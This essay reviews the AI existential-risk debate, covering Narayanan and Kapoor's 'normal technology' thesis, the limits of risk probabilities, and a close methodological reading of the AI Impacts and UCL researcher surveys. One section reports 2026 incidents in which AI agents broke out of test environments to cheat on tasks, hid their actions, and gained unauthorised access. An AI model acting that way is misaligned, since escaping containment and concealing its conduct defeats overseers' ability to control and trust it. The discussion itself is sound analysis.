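Slow adoption of AI does not protect against people who mean harm. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this issue in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, agreeing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new AI capability helps attackers or defenders more.

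Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation would delay their spread by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models follow so closely behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They would rather strengthen defenses at the points where an attack has to succeed. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders, whether or not the customer had help from an AI. They also point out that for years anyone could download automatic tools that found software flaws better than people could, and that defenders came to rely on them. This shows that defenders can catch up, but not that they always will, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

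The best reply on loss of control is that the companies developing AI are also its keenest users. An AI company that wants a model to run its experiments does not have to wait for a hospital board or an aviation regulator. It can give the model broad access immediately, and a rival's progress gives it a reason to. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it does not settle whether people will give AI systems that power, and a business may find that checking a system's work costs more than trusting it.

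Other critics dislike the label "normal technology" itself. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of understating AI's impact while promising not to. Audrey Watters, an education technology writer and critic of AI, rejects the word "normal" from the opposite side of the debate in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but that a good team of forecasters with simple tools is already nearly as accurate as the evidence allows. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the limit.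 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. The prediction about persuasion looks more likely to fail, because a company can let a model talk to millions of people and reward it each time it changes someone's mind, whereas election forecasters get one result every few years.

### Probabilities without a track record

A person could accept all five premises of the catastrophe argument and still think that nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider whether past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's own record could justify a probability estimate to a skeptic. They find that none of these can do so for extinction by AI.

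Astronomers can justify an estimate of the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though this has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

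A good record of forecasting elections may not make someone right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical objection. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. For a danger whose real probability is one in a million, that forecaster reports 1% and so overstates it ten-thousandfold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree only on the rarest 1% of events, and their average scores barely differ.

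If the floor is ε (here 0.01), the average difference between their scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. The number of forecasts needed to tell this difference from luck grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively, so nobody would ever notice the exaggeration.

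The calculation matters most in disputes about very small risks. With a floor of 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which is a lot but not absurd. It therefore weakens an estimate of 1% more than it weakens Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, although both lack comparable cases.

Even a forecast with a good record can be misread. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought a machine could pass those exams without being able to replace a worker, let alone take over the world.

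Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rough estimates of AI risk are a problem even if everyone knows they are rough, because governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and writing a guess as a percentage does not make it a justification. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also object to surveys that average many researchers' guesses, partly because of non-response bias.

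One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, yet they consider that risk impossible to estimate. The reader also asked why a policy must do good if the risk is negligible but needn't if the risk is high. Governments have spent enormous sums on deterring nuclear war without a validated estimate of its probability. The difficulty of estimating the risk is a good reason to distrust a policy that makes sense if the risk is 5% but not if it is 1%.

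Another reader argued that estimates of AI risk lack a shared baseline, a problem that better forecasting would not fix. An astronomer can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline because companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may therefore be assuming quite different amounts of safety work.

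### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a response with two co-authors. They complained that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, has also criticised the focus on distant dangers.

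Part of this objection concerns motive. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that addressing a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from them than addressing the harms they are causing now. But motive is weak evidence of whether a claim is true, and many people who fear extinction, including Bengio, do not run an AI company.

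The sceptics disagree about whom the alarm helps. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks it has made the leading companies richer. He writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. LeCun told Forlini that the same warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither has shown what investors would have done without the warnings, and investors may simply have been funding companies whose products sell.

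The claim that worry about extinction displaces other worries is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned people were about each type of risk.

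Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but left their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs as high as before. If talk of extinction were a distraction, that concern would be expected to fall. Across the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as one example of a general pattern, in which worrying about one of AI's dangers does not usually stop people worrying about another.

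The experiments are large and answer the question they were designed for, but critics such as Gebru and Bender also worry about effects the experiments did not measure. Someone who has just read a few headlines can worry more about everything at once, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha of Tech Policy Press wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion and policy conversations that September, as they seemed to do at least once a year. Sinha also argues that talk of rogue minds steers lawmakers towards the wrong problems. To test that, a researcher would have to track bills, budgets and the amount of press coverage over several years.

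Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would make it easier to discover that a model discriminates against job applicants or has tried to escape its test environment. Other measures may reduce one kind of harm but add to the other. A rule that stops companies from releasing their models for anyone to download may keep a dangerous ability from terrorists, but it leaves power with a few large firms, one of the harms Gebru and Bender complained about.

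### The sceptics since September 2026

Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents challenged all of these positions. Marcus responded within two days. He accepted that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, and that superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he rejected the idea that it might kill everyone by 2030. He argued mainly that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need a way to destroy the entire human species, and that nobody had convincingly described one. He found Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak on this point. His argument, like Sienicki and Sienicki's similar one, counts more against extinction than against a permanent loss of control.

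LeCun and Jordan both blamed the incidents on bad engineering. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them, that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Jordan compared the tests to a chemical plant that allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get, and said that OpenAI had encouraged its agents' behaviour. A configuration error also led to the unauthorised access by Anthropic's Claude models, which lends their argument some support.

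Though a leaky test environment explains how agents got out, it doesn't explain why they tried. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves to break out so that they could cheat on their tasks, and hid what they were doing. If he is right, they were pursuing an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted, which is close to what people mean by misalignment. LeCun also calls such incidents "totally preventable", which may be true but is reassuring only if the companies prevent them.

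Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted more than the others, but only on one point. In 2025, they said that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, and that researchers were nowhere close to it anyway. They admitted in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026, that exception was part of the main argument. In a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that he was not losing sleep over it.

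In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The organisation will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite a test in which leading AI agents did their own research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected. This result does not contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, because that estimate covered well-specified tasks.

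AI progress through late 2026 has therefore weakened the sceptics' case mainly where they said that a particular ability was far away. It is much weaker evidence that capable systems gain power over people or that institutions adopt them quickly, and it has not supplied the past cases needed to estimate a probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their framework, since it concerns what happens after a model exists. New models therefore don't easily discredit the framework, but it is also hard to say what would count against it before the damage was done. The test of AI research is more useful in this respect because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the group will lose one of its main reasons for thinking that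 AI cannot yet do open-ended research.

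## What researchers answer when asked for a probability

The few dozen prominent people quoted so far all chose to speak in public, and their views are a poor guide to what thousands of less prominent researchers think. Müller and Bostrom made an early attempt to survey researchers in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, a figure that includes both existential catastrophe and much milder bad outcomes.

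The figures journalists now quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted a first version with these results under the same title in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

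AI Impacts has not yet published the 2024 answers. Grace wrote in July 2025 that they would be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The newest published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a more recent survey in November 2026. More than half of the researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that preference does not show how probable they think a catastrophe is.

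### Who took part and what they read

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team tried to write to everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The smaller 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17%, replied. The 2016 survey also covered only those two conferences.

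In 2023 the team tested whether payment would get more researchers to reply, offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team then offered it to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

All respondents got one question about how the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" would turn out in the long run. The survey defined such intelligence as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume it would eventually arrive and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

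Near the end, each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the period differed:

- The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The loss-of-control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
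- The 100-year version again named "future AI advances", but added "within the next 100 years".

Only 655 people answered the 100-year version because respondents were randomly assigned to different versions. In total, 95% of respondents answered one version or another, so critics are mistaken when they take counts like 655 to mean that most respondents skipped the subject. Random assignment also makes the versions comparable. The groups should be alike, so any difference between their answers comes from either chance or the wording.

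### Ten answers

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, and the mean is 18.3%. Four of the ten say 10% or more and six say 5% or more, but only two say exactly 5%.

The mean is more than three times the median because two people gave very high answers. If the highest answer had been 30% instead of 90%, the mean would have fallen to 12.3% and the median would not have changed. Neither figure is the group's "true" view, since a few extreme answers can move the mean a lot and the median doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are.

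The real answers look much like this.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 19 points | – |
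| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 29 points | – |
| Loss-of-control version | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| 100-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

A dash marks a figure that Grace and colleagues do not report. The "width of the middle half" is the difference between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest.

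The spread of the answers matters at least as much as the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general version of the question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean. Two researchers picked at random could easily disagree as much as LeCun and Hinton do. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Some of the models' explanations cited expert surveys, so the models were probably repeating what people had written. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the risk will therefore get the false impression that researchers agree.

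In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the means for the two direct questions asked in both years barely changed. These surveys cannot show whether estimates rose after the incidents of summer 2026.

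### What a 5% answer leaves out

The rest of the 2023 survey confirms that researchers' estimates of the risk do not determine their views on policy. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. But only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed.

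Respondents also read a summary of Russell's worry that a very capable AI system may do exactly what it is asked and still not deliver what people wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. And 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is surprising, because most of the group put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Perhaps they were thinking of concerns held by the public or shown in films, and considered their own better informed.

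Respondents rated eleven possible problems over the next thirty years and worried most about false information such as deepfakes. About 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups having powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The ratings don't distinguish how bad a problem would be from how likely it is.

### How news reports get the numbers wrong

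In 2023, about 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at at least 5%. News reports have described this as 58% of researchers thinking there is a 5% risk. In the example above, that would mean reporting that six of the ten put the risk at 5%, when one of those six said 50% and another said 90%. Dropping the words "at least" makes the researchers look more united and less worried than they are.

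Reports also describe the 5% median as an average, as in "researchers on average see a 5% chance". In everyday English an average is a mean, and the means in 2023 ranged from 9% to 19%, depending on the question. Calling the median an average therefore understates the average, but reporting the mean instead would not be much better, because readers would mistake the view of a worried minority for the typical one. A careful reporter would write that half the researchers gave 5% or less, half gave 5% or more, and about four in ten gave at least 10%.

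The worst misreading of the 5% figure is that 5% of AI researchers are worried about extinction. The figure is a probability that researchers gave, not the share of researchers who are worried. Of the 2,704 people who answered, about 1,560 gave a probability of 5% or more, whereas 5% of them would be 135 people.

### Did worried people answer more often?

Since 85% of the people invited did not take part, non-response bias is the most obvious objection. If people who fear AI were keener to fill in a survey about its future, the results would exaggerate the fear. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question as the general version, before the event began. People who attend an event on AI risk are clearly not a random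 sample, though part of the gap may come from changes to the wording, a multiple-choice format and the two years between the surveys.

Grace answers the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to each researcher individually, paid them, sent several reminders and kept the invitation vague. Only about 15% of people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question were among the least worried. This reassurance applies to 2023 much more than to 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

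The team also looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. These differences seem to matter little for the headline figure. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median, and 59% of the highly cited authors put an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, almost exactly the share among all respondents. People who had studied in Asia answered slightly less often and gave a higher median on the direct questions, 10%, so their lower response rate would have pulled the results down.

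Grace's most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about these effects, so safety specialists made up at most roughly a tenth of the sample. A campaign by people already worried about AI therefore cannot explain the 5% figure.

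The survey may still have a subtler bias. Unease about AI may be enough to make someone spend 16 minutes on a survey about its future, even if they haven't thought much about the subject. Demographic checks cannot detect this because they don't compare people's beliefs. Some sceptics also choose not to take part. In 2024, twelve people who declined told the team why. One objected that long-term risks get attention at the expense of "systemic problems", and another disliked the survey as advocacy for slowing AI progress.

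In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of the people who did not answer would have done the same, the share for the whole field would be below half and the median below 5%. That is a gap of only nine points, so the exact median could easily be wrong for the whole field. The broader finding, that this view is not confined to a fringe, is much harder to overturn. Even if only 20% of the people who did not answer would have given 5% or more, about a quarter of the field would still have done so.

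Surveys by other teams give somewhat lower figures but still show concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors and received 524 responses (20%). The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target group took part in that survey, and a larger one from University College London in 2025 had a 4% response rate. The 15% response rate for Grace and colleagues' own survey is good by the field's standards, but still low enough that its 5% estimate is too rough to distinguish from 3%.

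### Who ran and paid for the surveys

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both also support work on preventing disaster from AI, so a critic might suspect that they wanted alarming results. Critics also point out that the people who run the surveys have ties to the small AI safety community. Grace, for example, could list Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one of her affiliations on the survey invitations.

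Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then reintroduce it to please funders. She also has some data on affiliation. In 2022 she sent invitations with different names and logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and Yudkowsky's institute, and some with none. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

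Her reply about money mostly concerns motives, which outsiders cannot check, but they can check the work, which is more reassuring. The team registered its analysis plan in advance for the 2023 survey and published the questions and anonymised answers, which Kauk could use to reproduce the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%. Funding could still have affected which questions the team chose to ask. A group with different interests might have asked for the probability that AI prevents a catastrophe, or left out extinction altogether. But half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, so it did not simply steer people towards that subject.

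### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

All three direct questions put extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so a headline about a 5% risk of extinction goes beyond what any respondent said. If one researcher gives 4% to extinction and 1% to people surviving with no control over their future, and another gives 0.1% and 4.9%, both will answer 5%, although the first thinks extinction forty times as likely as the second does. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome is even vaguer, since it mentions extinction only as an example.

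Grace accepts this criticism. She combined the two to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not anyone survived. The question works for that purpose, but she says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers are often more concerned about those. The 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the typical answer about existential risk, but an upper limit for the typical answer about everyone dying, which could be far lower.

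### Do people mean it when they write 5%?

Most people, including most AI researchers, never have to put a number on a rare event. When asked for a percentage, they may think of whole numbers between 0 and 100 and pick a small one to mean "unlikely", even though their real belief might be one in ten thousand.

A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that estimates could depend enormously on how the question is asked. They asked college graduates from the general public how likely AI was to cause an existential disaster. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Another group answered in the usual way, and nothing else differed between them. The first group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A cut of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in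 20 million.

Grace replies that someone whose real guess is one in a million, rounding to a whole number, would more likely write 0% or 1% than 5%. Many people also wrote 10%, 20% or 50%, and she thinks it would be strange if those answers were sincere while 5% just meant "almost never". To her knowledge, the effect has turned up only once. She also notes that researchers who have thought hard about AI risk, and so have probably come across other rare dangers, give slightly higher figures than others.

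The median of the ten answers depends heavily on the two people who said 5%. If the people who said 1% and 2% really meant one in a million, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall only from 18.3% to 18.0%. If the two who said 5% also meant one in a million, the median would fall to almost zero, though four in ten would still put the risk at 10% or more. The share of high answers is therefore safer to rely on than the median.

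Grace's last argument is weaker, because people may think a lot about AI risk precisely because it worries them. Karger's experiment does not show that the lower numbers are right, since mentioning lightning may free people from the habit of answering in whole percentages or may push them towards absurdly small numbers. AI researchers work with numbers every day, so they may be less easily swayed than the public, but nobody has published the same test on them. The professional forecasters whom Karger's team recruited for a tournament also gave much lower figures than the AI researchers in these surveys, which makes it hard to assume that the usual format produces the more considered answer.

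Some answers in the AI Impacts surveys are inconsistent with each other. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the loss-of-control question should get a lower figure than the general one. In both years it got a higher one. In 2023 the means were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general question, and the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The most likely reason is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome covers more than the general question and assumes that very powerful AI will exist, so its mean should be higher. It was only 9%, perhaps because people assign less to the worst outcome when they must divide 100% among five.

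Forecasts of dates shift even more with how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Respondents asked for the chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence by a given year put the even-odds date 34 years away, while those asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level put it 17 years away.

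Grace and colleagues point out these inconsistencies themselves and say that the forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts defends the survey more narrowly, as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. If that claim were true, the public would have good reason to relax, but the answers show that it is false, even allowing for all the objections here.

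### A survey that could settle the dispute

Much of this argument has gone on for years because each side can only guess what the 85% who did not respond think. If 15% of researchers respond and 40% of them give a risk of 10% or more, the true share in the whole field could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on the views of those who did not answer. Inviting two hundred thousand researchers instead of two thousand would not narrow this range. If 70% responded and the same share of them gave that answer, the range would shrink to between 28% and 58%.

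A better design would therefore take a small random sample from the same list of authors, say 600 people, and spend heavily on persuading them to answer, while sending everyone else the ordinary $50 invitation. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If $500 each persuaded 420 of the 600 to answer, the payments would come to $210,000, about twice what the team spent in 2023. Nobody knows whether $500 would be enough, but the attempt would be informative anyway. If the better-paid group gave much lower probabilities, worried people had been overrepresented among those who answered for $50. If the two groups gave similar answers, critics would have to argue that the 30% who still didn't answer were very different from the roughly 55% who answered only because of the larger payment.

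The same survey should test whether the format of the question changes the answers. Half the respondents would answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". Within each half, some would first see examples of rare events, some examples of common events, and some no examples. Everyone would then see their answer in both forms, such as 5% and "1 in 20", and could change it. Extinction and permanent disempowerment would be separate questions with the same end date, such as 2100. To address the suspicion about funders, someone like Grace and someone like Narayanan could agree on the wording before an ordinary polling company sent out the survey, and each could write down in advance which results would change their mind.

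If the median stayed near 5% in every format, critics could no longer attribute it to careless use of percentages. If it fell to one in a million among people who had seen the lightning example, and they kept that figure after seeing it written as a percentage, the 5% would result mostly from how the question was asked.

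## What researchers answer when asked what worries them

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them type their answers in a blank box. Unlike a survey question about human extinction, this one did not prompt respondents to consider a risk that might never have crossed their minds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only about 3% of the answers named existential risk. They present the result as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers receive.

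### Whom the UCL team reached

No list of the world's AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The papers had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

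AI Impacts had invited only researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in one journal. The UCL list is broader and includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools, as well as social scientists who study AI. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and only 8% in China. The survey was available only in English. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia gave a higher median risk than others, so a shortage of Chinese respondents may have slightly lowered the UCL figure for existential risk.

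| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Gave answers that the team used | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote something in the empty box | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4% rate that some people quote counts only the responses the team used, which came from people who finished and had ticked "yes" on the consent form. Both figures are correct, but 7.6% is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 15%, because AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question. AI Impacts also left dead email addresses out of its calculation. Including them would have lowered its rate to just under 14%, still nearly twice UCL's 7.6%.

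### What they wrote

The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software that didn't help. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51, including some for answers that fitted nowhere else, and put each answer into up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

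| Selected category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as by criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

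Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. There were so many categories that even the most common worry got barely a tenth of the answers. Only 4.5% named bias, but that doesn't mean 95% of AI researchers don't care about it. A headline that 97% of them are not worried about extinction would be wrong for the same reason.

The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided the subject. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk and an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although AI Impacts had asked about extinction and disempowerment together. They put an answer saying that AGI was coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. The five categories that deal with advanced AI or its control (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) add up to 12%.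 Some answers may count more than once, since the shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, so between 4% and 12% of people named at least one of the five.

O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories for another worry, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Those four categories add up to 26.8%, so few answers fell into more than one of them. If the five categories on advanced AI overlapped as little, about 11% of respondents named one of them, which would put the subject level with malicious use at the top of the table. That figure may include people who did not fear a catastrophe. One respondent counted under "advanced AI" called AGI "the most interesting one". Karanam warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since more people wrote about alignment and control than about existential risk.

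Respondents' worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

UCL's 3% is a share of people, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability researchers gave. A single group can easily produce both figures, as the table illustrates with a hundred invented researchers.

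| Researchers | Probability each gives to an extremely bad outcome | Biggest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Hype, bias or privacy |
| 20 | 5% | Misinformation |
| 35 | 15% | Criminals using AI, or lost jobs |
| 3 | 80% | Extinction |

The median probability given by the hundred researchers in the table is 5%, and the mean is about 9%. Fifty-eight say at least 5%, and 38 say at least 10%. AI Impacts got the same four results in 2023 when it asked about an "extremely bad" outcome. Yet only three people in the table name extinction as their biggest worry, as in the UCL survey.

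Ana, the invented researcher who trains models to read medical scans, would fit in the second row. She would tell AI Impacts that the risk of extinction is 5% and tell UCL that she worries about missed tumours.

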